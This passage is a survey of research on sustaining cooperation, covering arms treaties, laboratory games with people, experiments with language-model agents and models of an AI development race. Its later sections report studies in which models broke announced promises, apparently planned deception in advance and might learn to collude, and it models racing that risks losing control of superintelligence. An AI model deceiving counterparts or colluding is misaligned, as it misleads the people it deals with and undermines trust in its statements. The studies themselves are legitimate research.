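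The contrast suggests that inspection matters, but the treaties also differ in other ways. A missile is much harder to hide than a culture of bacteria, which may have legitimate medical uses. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to reduce Soviet military spending at the time of the INF Treaty, and he might have destroyed the missiles even under weaker inspections. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

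New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could check for cheating by counting the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still observe the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The treaty allowed only one extension. When that ran out on 5 February 2026, the two governments had not agreed on a successor, which left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without any treaty limits.

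### Cartels nobody caught and treaties nobody signed

Historians know most about institutions that lasted long enough to leave records. Rivals who considered a treaty or a cartel and gave up may leave almost nothing to study. The record of cartels is also biased in the other direction, because the best-run ones may never have been caught. Placé's notes became available only because the American government prosecuted the refiners.

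States often keep treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, as the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996. A good record of compliance with such treaties does not show that their enforcement provisions work, or that states would obey more demanding treaties.

Nobody can rerun events without an institution, so the nearest substitute is to compare the same rivals before and after the institution changed. Other things usually change too. The fall in WTO complaints after 2019 coincided with a pandemic and a shift in American trade policy. Philip IV was at war with Flanders when he seized the Flemish merchants' goods, and the fighting would have kept some merchants away from Champagne even if his officials had treated them fairly.

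## Laboratory experiments with people

To study repeated play, experimenters usually have anonymous students play a prisoner's dilemma on computers. After each round, a random draw decides whether the pair will play another, so a 75 per cent chance of continuing gives a δ of 0.75. When the pair's game ends, each student starts again with a different partner.

### Learning whether to cooperate

The first experiments of this kind gave the theory little support. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play against a computer program. When they raised the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent, the share of people who cooperated in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent.

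Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled later experiments and found that people need practice. Their data cover more than 157,000 choices by 2,415 people, nearly all of whom played in at least seven relationships. For the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply the following rates of cooperation in the first round.

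| Chance of another round (δ) | First relationship | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 38% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 59% | 69% |

Beginners are only a little more likely to cooperate when they expect a long relationship. With experience, they learn to defect when there will be no further rounds and to cooperate when more rounds are likely.

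People also respond to how a relationship ends. In 2005 Dal Bó found that people cooperated more when another round was always possible than when they knew which round was the last, even if the expected length was the same. When people know the last round, cooperation usually collapses as it approaches. This fits the theory, although an experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no more cooperation overall with a random ending than with a known one.

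### Why people leave a good equilibrium unused

By the seventh relationship, 49 per cent of people cooperated in the first round where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it was not. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had seen cooperation fade where it was not an equilibrium. The theory therefore predicts fairly well where cooperation will fail, but about half of people defected even where it could succeed.

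The rates also varied widely between experiments that all met the condition for equilibrium. The table gives four examples, with payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1.

| Lone defector earns | Lone cooperator earns | δ | Lowest δ for equilibrium | Confidence needed to cooperate | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 5% | 86% |
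| 4.57 | −0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 10% | 60% |
| 3.17 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 23% | 44% |
| 3 | −7 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 80% | at most 5% |

The fifth column shows the minimum probability a player must assign to the other using grim trigger, rather than permanent defection, for grim trigger to be the better choice. With the usual payoffs this is (1 − δ)/δ, as calculated earlier. The equilibrium condition does not include the loss from cooperating while the other defects, but people evidently care about it. In the last row, this loss is so large that almost nobody risks cooperating.

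Across all the data, people who needed more than 50 per cent confidence cooperated about as rarely as people who would never meet again. Needing less than 50 per cent did not guarantee cooperation, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates only where the confidence needed was very low. These results contradict the common assumption among economists that firms able to collude will settle on the most profitable equilibrium.

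Luck also affects whether people cooperate. People were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a relationship that happened to last 15 rounds than after one that lasted 5, although most could correctly state how many rounds to expect. A few early encounters could therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs to develop different habits.

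Most people who cooperate do so conditionally. In an experiment with the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.75, about 40 per cent of players seemed to follow tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. About 21 per cent followed grim trigger, 30 per cent always defected, and nobody cooperated unconditionally. People therefore make the threat the theory relies on, often in a more forgiving form than grim trigger.

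### Talk and fines

Theory predicts that talking will not increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, or in a larger group whose members each gain by contributing less than their share. Psychologists call such situations social dilemmas. In 1995 David Sally reviewed more than 100 experiments on them from 1958 to 1992. He found that people who could talk cooperated about 45 percentage points more often in games played once, and about 40 points more often in repeated games with talk before each round.

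*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), a later review, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can talk cooperates more than about 84 per cent of people who cannot. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face conversation and 0.46 for written messages. The review also found that talking helped larger groups more than smaller ones, and that it made no clear difference whether people talked before or during the game.

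Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared the effects of talk and penalties. In their experiment, eight people shared a resource that worked like a fishery. In each round, everyone divided tokens between a safe investment and the shared resource, which returned less per token the more the group put in. Each person gained by investing more in the shared resource than was good for the group.

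Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, members could not talk but could pay a fee to fine each other. A third set talked once and could then use fines. The results below are for groups whose members each had 25 tokens.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain achieved | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
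| Repeated conversation | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without talk | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation and fines the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Groups whose members could fine each other but not talk spent so much on punishment that they ended up worse off than groups whose members could do neither. Groups that had agreed on a plan rarely needed to fine anyone. However, the groups in the last row chose to have fines, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

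*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) also found that talk worked better than fines when people shared a resource of this kind. Fines alone did not increase cooperation or the yield. Most earlier evidence for fines came from simpler games in which each extra contribution is always worth the same amount.

These results count against Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. The laboratory groups had no ruler, and many did well without any means of punishment, although their members had little to fear from each other.

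### Why people keep promises they could break

One explanation is that people dislike breaking their word. Suppose that defecting against a partner who kept an agreement feels as bad as losing an amount *b*. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector then gets 3 − *b*. If *b* is above 1, this is less than the 2 each player gets from mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A player should keep the agreement if they think the probability that their partner will keep it is at least 1/*b*, which is two in three when *b* is 1.5.

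In 2008 the economist Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep a promise because they made it or because they don't want to disappoint someone who is relying on it. After players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them new partners without telling those partners. The players who switched could see any promise their new partner had received from someone else. They were less likely to keep that promise than other players were to keep their own, even though the partners' expectations were just as high in both cases. People therefore seem to feel bound mainly by their own word.

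But promises may not be the main reason that talking in person increases cooperation. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) found that a face-to-face conversation raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 41 points of the increase (74 per cent) to people judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. The remaining 15 or so points included the effects of both promises and the warmer feelings that come from meeting someone. This may be why written messages have a weaker effect, since they can convey a promise but reveal less about the person making it.

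People who cared only about money would not benefit from recognising a cooperative partner, because they would still defect. Many people must therefore prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, even when the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and talking helps these people find each other.

Psychologists have also suggested that conversation makes strangers feel like members of one group. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argued instead that conversation leads people to follow social norms, such as keeping promises. Pavitt's (2018) review, *The path to cooperative action during group social dilemmas*, treats group identity, norms and trust as working together, which makes it hard to measure the contribution of each.

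Finally, people who understand the game can explain it to others. This probably mattered in Ostrom and colleagues' experiment, where a group had to work out how many tokens to invest. It can't matter much in a prisoner's dilemma with two players and two choices, because there is little to work out.

### Aumann's objection in the laboratory

Aumann had argued that a promise to cooperate is worthless if the person making it would gain from being believed whether or not they planned to keep it. In 2000 the economist Gary Charness tested this in a stag hunt with payoffs that created this incentive. One player sent a message about what they would do, and then both chose. Most pairs cooperated, as Farrell and Rabin had suspected.

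Charness then reversed the order, so that senders chose an action before describing it, and messages led to cooperation less often. A sender who has already decided to defect has a clear reason to lie, but one who hasn't decided yet may be making a plan. Aumann's reasoning seems to fit better when the sender has already chosen.

A 2001 experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton gave Aumann's argument more support. Both players could send messages, and the payoffs varied. Communication generally increased cooperation, but agreements were more fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate regardless of what they planned to do themselves. These payoffs weakened promises, as Aumann argued, but did not make them worthless.

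Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race. Players who could exchange messages armed less often, even when the only equilibrium without talk was for everyone to arm. This agrees with the model's main prediction. But talk also increases cooperation where theory predicts no effect, so the result does not show that people used the model's strategy, in which moderately aggressive players identify themselves as Hawks.

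Khan also tested the later model, in which an extremist provokes a conflict by sending a public message. In some versions of the experiment, more players chose the aggressive action when a third party could make a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The players may have ignored the recommendations, which is also an equilibrium of the model. Unlike India and Pakistan, they also had no history of hostility for a provocateur to exploit.

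### Better evidence and harsher punishment

Awaya and Krishna showed that rivals with poor evidence about each other can cooperate if they compare their observations, because these match less often when somebody cheats. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use this kind of evidence.

Students at the University of Konstanz played a prisoner's dilemma with an 80 per cent chance of another round. They saw only a signal of each player's choice, and each signal was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one version, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same choice, even when the signals were wrong. If the signals differed, one player must have cheated. In the other version, errors in the two signals were independent, so a signal of cheating could always be a mistake.

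People cooperated 78 per cent of the time with matching signals and 79 per cent with independent ones, although the theory predicts more cooperation with matching signals. Players could sustain cooperation in equilibrium at any δ of at least 0.54 when signals matched, but needed at least 0.81 when signals were independent, slightly above the δ in the experiment.

This was not because they failed to understand the evidence. More than half of the players with matching signals used strategies that depended on whether the signals matched. Most of these players defected permanently after the first mismatch. With independent signals, about three-quarters of players seemed to cooperate whatever they saw.

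The difference was clearest when a player had cooperated and only the signal about the partner was bad. With independent signals, 79 per cent cooperated again, compared with 33 per cent with matching signals, where this combination proved that the partner had cheated. Better evidence made cheating easier to punish, but it also meant that partners no longer got the benefit of the doubt. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with matching signals and by 9 points with independent ones.

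The sugar refiners were similarly lenient when they ignored isolated offences that might have been mistakes. Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about communication. Everyone could see both signals, so cooperation did not depend on honest reports. Players in both versions could also chat for two minutes before each relationship, which may explain why they were so forgiving when the theory predicted cooperation would fail.

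### An honest hearing but no more peace

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested Hörner and colleagues' mediator, who helps only by controlling what each side learns. Two students, each secretly strong or weak, had to divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. Players of equal strength got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one got all 70.

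In one version, the players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent confidential messages to a computer that ran the best possible mediation programme. Everyone could see the programme on a screen. In a third, another student acted as the mediator and could choose an equal split, a 70–30 split in either player's favour, or walking out. The last column of the table shows what should happen if everyone is honest with the computer and accepts its proposals.

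| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it, when half of players were strong | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it, when a third were strong | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace when half were strong | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Peace when a third were strong | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

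Confidentiality made weak players about twice as likely to tell the truth to the computer as to each other. But the computer did not produce more peace than direct messages, and the human mediators produced less. When half of all players were strong and both players in a pair claimed to be, the human mediators walked out 36 per cent of the time, while the computer was programmed to do so 50 per cent of the time. The human mediators had no training, and they changed partners every round, so they could not build a reputation for carrying out the threat to walk out.

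The computer's programme failed partly because it left no margin for lies. When half of players are strong, the programme sometimes proposes an equal split to a strong player without revealing whether the opponent is also strong. If everyone is honest, the opponent has a 4/7 chance of being strong. Fighting would then earn the strong player 50 on average, exactly what the proposal offers.

Now suppose one weak player in ten claims to be strong. A strong player offered an equal split is then slightly more likely to face a weak opponent and would earn 50.3 on average by fighting, so refusing is better even if every other player accepts. The advantage of refusing grows if other strong players also refuse, because accepting then changes the outcome only against weak opponents, from whom a strong player could take 70 by fighting. Casella and colleagues proved that in this game any lying, however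 rare, eliminates the equilibrium in which strong players accept.

The students rejected equal splits less often than this reasoning implies, but strong players who had told the truth still turned down more than a third of them. Only five of the 72 students in these sessions always behaved as the best equilibrium requires.

In theory, if a mediator never hid the opponent's strength, a few lies would not cause honest strong players to refuse its proposals, but the rate of peace would fall from 87.5 to 80 per cent. When only a third of players were strong, the computer hid nothing, yet peace was no more common than with direct messages. Many strong players concealed their strength and then rejected the computer's proposal. They lost nothing by doing so, because against a weak opponent they got 70 points whether they fought or told the truth and accepted.

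In both cases, small departures from the best strategy cost the players little but caused many conflicts. In an earlier draft, Casella and colleagues calculated that two-thirds of weak players lost at most 5 per cent of their earnings this way. These results matter for Meirowitz and colleagues' argument that mediation, unlike direct talks, does not encourage arming, because the mediator in their model also has to hide information from the strong. Simpler mediation may do better. Andreas Blume and colleagues found that when only one side had a secret, a mediator who sometimes garbled messages made people more honest and moderately raised their payoffs.

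### Strangers who pay to punish

A mediator who cannot enforce a settlement depends on the parties to accept it, but people will sometimes enforce norms at their own expense. In 2004 Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let an observer watch two people play a prisoner's dilemma and pay to reduce either player's earnings. Although observers gained nothing by doing this, up to about 60 per cent of them punished players who defected. When victims could punish, they did so much more severely than observers did.

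Some outsiders will therefore punish cheats without the incentives that Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcers need. But a potential cheat may have less to fear from outsiders than from its victim. And the fact that observers in an experiment will give up a small sum to punish a cheat does not show that a government would risk a trade war on another's behalf.

People may also choose to join a group that has sanctions once they have seen sanctions work. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members of both groups could contribute to a shared fund, but members of only one could punish or reward each other. At first, about a third chose the group with sanctions. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to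 almost nothing.

The students could move freely between groups and see how each was doing. A state considering joining a treaty usually has no comparable group to observe, and it may be unable to leave at once if the treaty works badly.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as cheats. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same experiment in 16 cities. People in groups of four could contribute up to 20 tokens to a shared fund and then pay to punish each other. Average contributions ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to fewer than six in Athens. In some cities, people often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences.

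Punishing cooperators weakens deterrence in the same way extortion does. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) found that the power to punish increased cooperation more in societies where people generally trust each other. It may therefore increase cooperation least among rivals who distrust each other most.

### From students to firms and states

The stakes in these experiments were small. Casella and colleagues' students earned $28 on average for about 90 minutes, and Bao and colleagues' earned about €19 for two hours. But larger sums do not necessarily end cooperation. In the British television programme *Golden Balls*, two contestants talked and then each chose to split a prize or try to steal it. The prize averaged more than $20,000, and about half of the contestants chose to split. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard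 Thaler, who studied the programme in 2012, suggested that even these sums seemed small to contestants who had seen much larger ones earlier in the game. The contestants also knew that their friends and families would be watching.

Firms and states are organisations, and groups tend to behave more competitively than individuals, as the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues found in a 2003 review of experiments comparing the two. Members of a group can encourage each other's greed, share the blame for it, and expect the worst of another group.

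The personal effects of talk may also be weaker between organisations. If people feel bound mainly by promises they made themselves, as Vanberg found, a new president or chief executive may feel free to break a predecessor's promises. A leader who meets a rival in person may judge that individual correctly and still learn little about the generals, shareholders or successors who will influence what happens next.

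Findings that depend on incentives are more likely to carry over from the laboratory. An agreement that leaves one side almost indifferent between accepting and fighting will be fragile whoever the players are. A state that would suffer badly by cooperating alone needs to be very confident that its rival will cooperate too, whatever its leaders are like. But organisations, unlike students, can pay analysts to work out a strategy, hire experienced mediators and spend months checking evidence.

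Rivals outside the laboratory may have less chance to learn by experience. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, the chance of another round had little effect on people in their first relationship, and had its full effect only after they had started and finished several. Two nuclear powers cannot practise like this. If they respond like beginners, the prospect of a long future will restrain them less than the later relationships in these experiments suggest.

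## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can run similar experiments on language models, AI systems that read and write text, by describing a game to a model and asking what it would do. Remedies are easier to compare this way than with people because the same model can play under many sets of rules. Tewolde and colleagues used this approach in CoopEval, which they believe is the first study to compare several ways of supporting cooperation on the same agents.

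### Six models and four games

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned step by step before choosing and one that answered directly. They told each model to maximise its own points. They left out the names of the games to discourage memorised answers, but one model still recognised the prisoner's dilemma.

The prisoner's dilemma had the usual payoffs. In a public goods game, three players each chose whether to contribute to a fund that grew by half before all three divided it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, both earned that amount. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2 and the other earned it minus 2, so each had a reason to undercut the other until both reached 2. In a trust game, one player chose whether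 to invest and the other chose whether to share the proceeds. Each earned 10 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did, but the second player could earn 20 by keeping all the proceeds.

The models played each game as a single round, and then with one of these additions:

- Repetition: the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three.
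- Reputation: partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Delegated mediation: players could let a mediator act for them.
- Contracts: players could sign an agreement that attached payments between them to each action.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all voted, and a proposal with the most approvals went forward. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

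Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these additions can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, they can reach that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium through a mediator or a contract, or through repetition or reputation if another round is likely enough. The proof for reputation needs the fuller histories, which let players tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. For the simpler version, and for histories cut short as in the experiment, they proved only that cooperation is an equilibrium, not that the threats behind it are credible. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium in every case.

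### How much the agents cooperated

In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
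| Single round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simple histories | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Delegated mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, it measures only how often the first player invested, because the two players' total is the same whether or not the second player shares. Leaving out the trust game does not change the ranking but widens the gap between contracts and repetition.

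In a single round, nearly all the models defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods. Selection then removed GPT-4o, which reduced cooperation further. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection increased cooperation because the models that cooperated reliably with each other earned the most. The selection method does not work for reputation, where partners keep changing. The results are encouraging, but the simulation only changed how common the six models were and could not introduce a new model built to exploit the others.

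Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's figure is very uncertain, since each combination of models played only three times.

### Why equal in theory was not equal in practice

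Repetition worked much worse in the traveller's dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, and too little patience cannot explain the low scores. Under grim trigger, players can cooperate if δ is at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma and at least 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, both well below the experiment's 0.8. In the traveller's dilemma, one low price is enough to ruin the result for both sellers, and GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

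Reputation suffered more from this problem. Except for the two Gemini models, the agents defected between 50 and 100 per cent of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. When a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A few early defections could therefore spread through the group by contagion, much as they can in a large community with a few bad members.

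Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. Uncertainty about the other players came up in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other arrangement. These reasons may not be what produced the choices, but other results also suggest that the agents handled histories badly. Fuller histories led to less cooperation, although the theorem is stronger with them. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple histories, cooperation fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the reverse of what theory predicts and of what experienced human players do.

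Mediators and contracts remove most of the uncertainty before anyone acts, and the group needs only one good design. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the others did. Contracts for the trust game were harder to write, and most models succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

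For a design to work, the agents also had to use it after choosing it. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, while agents signed the winning contracts more reliably. Sometimes GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best option but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". These failures to delegate explain most of the gap between mediators and contracts, which disappeared once selection had made GPT-4o and Qwen rare.

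The ranking of the mechanisms changed in a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check. Out of a possible 5 points, the agents averaged 3.7 in a single round, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators, 4.8 with repetition and at least 4.9 with either form of reputation. Contracts thus helped most when agents were tempted to defect and least when they feared that the other player would. In the second case, a payment scheme is unnecessary and gives the agents something else to misunderstand.

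The sellers in the traveller's dilemma "cooperate" by keeping prices high, as a cartel does. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Earlier studies suggested that models that reason before answering cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, running each model 100 times in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

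| Developer | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% | 96% |

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. When four models played that game for ten rounds, groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell below 50 per cent, because GPT-4o reduced its contributions faster than o1 raised its own. But they told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated, so a model that defected may not have guessed that its choice would have later consequences.

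In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose between a group with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with students. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round. The non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. All the non-reasoning models except GPT-4o-mini nearly always joined the group with sanctions. Unlike people, the non-reasoning models used rewards much more than punishments.

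The same data contain a counterexample. As OpenAI's o3-mini was set to reason for longer, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But its earnings fell to 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Like Ostrom and colleagues' groups that could fine each other but not talk, these agents seem to have lost more through punishment than they gained from cooperation.

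CoopEval found little of the earlier difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Both kinds defected in single rounds, and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with repetition (0.63 with reasoning, 0.65 without) and with mediators (0.87 with reasoning, 0.85 without). Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. Instructions probably matter too, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggested no goal to their models, whereas CoopEval asked for as many points as possible. A model that defects in a single prisoner's dilemma under that instruction is following it correctly. The more informative result is that such models cooperated when the rules rewarded cooperation, and usually cited their own interest as a reason.

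### Promises between agents

CoopEval left out cheap talk because it doesn't stop defection from being the better choice in a single prisoner's dilemma. But people cooperate more when they can talk, and other researchers have tested whether language models do too.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed nine models announcements of what each player, including the model itself, would do, then let the model choose in private. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than the figure suggests, because the experimenters wrote the announcements. They also covered every possible combination of actions, including selfish ones, so some departures helped the group. The researchers argue that a model that ignores an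 assigned promise would probably ignore its own as well, but Vanberg's finding that people feel bound mainly by their own word is a reason to doubt this.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which three models wrote their own announcements. Over ten rounds of six different games, the models stated a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Where deception was most common, the models had already planned to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The same model could always keep its word in one game and almost never in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and this difference gave some an advantage from the first round that lasted through all ten.

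In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small models exchange one-sentence messages before each of ten rounds. Across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, both models chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often with messages than without. But without messages, two of the four models switched actions in more than 90 per cent of rounds, even in a game where one action was better whatever the other player did. The messages may therefore have helped mainly by steadying erratic play rather than by building trust.

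*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples of larger models keeping and breaking promises. GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. Claude proposed mutual cooperation, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another exchange, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, so a false message may be a mistake about the game rather than a lie. These exchanges were selected, so they do not show how often each kind of exchange occurs.

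People seem to feel bound by what they tell a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot, and exchanging messages once before the game raised their cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point, although repeated conversation does increase cooperation further when two people play each other.

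### Agreements that agents negotiate

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied agreements in a setting closer to real bargaining. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, and each must hand over a chip of the right colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but a player who has already received help may refuse to help in return.

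The players can also negotiate a contract before they move. In one version, a separate language model turns their conversation into code that transfers the chips automatically, and a player who doesn't have enough chips for a transfer loses all its points. In another, the agreement stays in ordinary language and the model decides at each turn whether it covers the move, much as an arbitrator would. A third version lets players promise a share of their final points. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts can produce more cooperation than trading alone. Without contracts, the agents did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. That player has little to offer except a share of its eventual gains, and the other player has no reason to rely on that promise unless it is binding.

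### From agents to the companies that build them

In these experiments, the software enforced the agreements. CoopEval's contracts always paid out and its mediators always followed their published rules, so nobody had to catch a cheat, collect a fine or resist a bribe. The score of 0.80 therefore measures how well agents design and accept binding agreements when enforcement is guaranteed. Repeated play needs no enforcer, so its score of 0.59 is a better guide for rivals who don't have one. Even that score is probably too high for most real rivalries, because the agents saw exactly what their partners had done.

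The models played for points, which they had been told to seek. A company has no fixed table of payoffs and must weigh revenue, law, reputation and the views of people who disagree with each other. A model's play also doesn't reveal its developer's intentions. OpenAI built both GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most single-round games, and GPT-5.2, which almost always defected in them. Neither result helps to predict whether OpenAI would delay a product if its competitors did the same.

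## Game-theoretic models of competition between AI developers

Whether an AI developer would match its rivals' restraint depends on how much it expects the winner of the race to gain and how likely it thinks the race is to end in a disaster that hurts everyone. Outsiders cannot observe either belief directly, so theorists have worked out what game the developers would be playing under different beliefs, and what would follow.

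### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that could develop superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which remove this risk but slow it down. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both lose C.

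Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. In one example, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm it would suffer in a disaster. This is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.6, so the state will then pause if its rival does. It will pause against a rival that races only if C is above 8.9.

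| Winner's advantage (W) | Chance that a racer beats a paused rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Pausing always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 82% | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 68% | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

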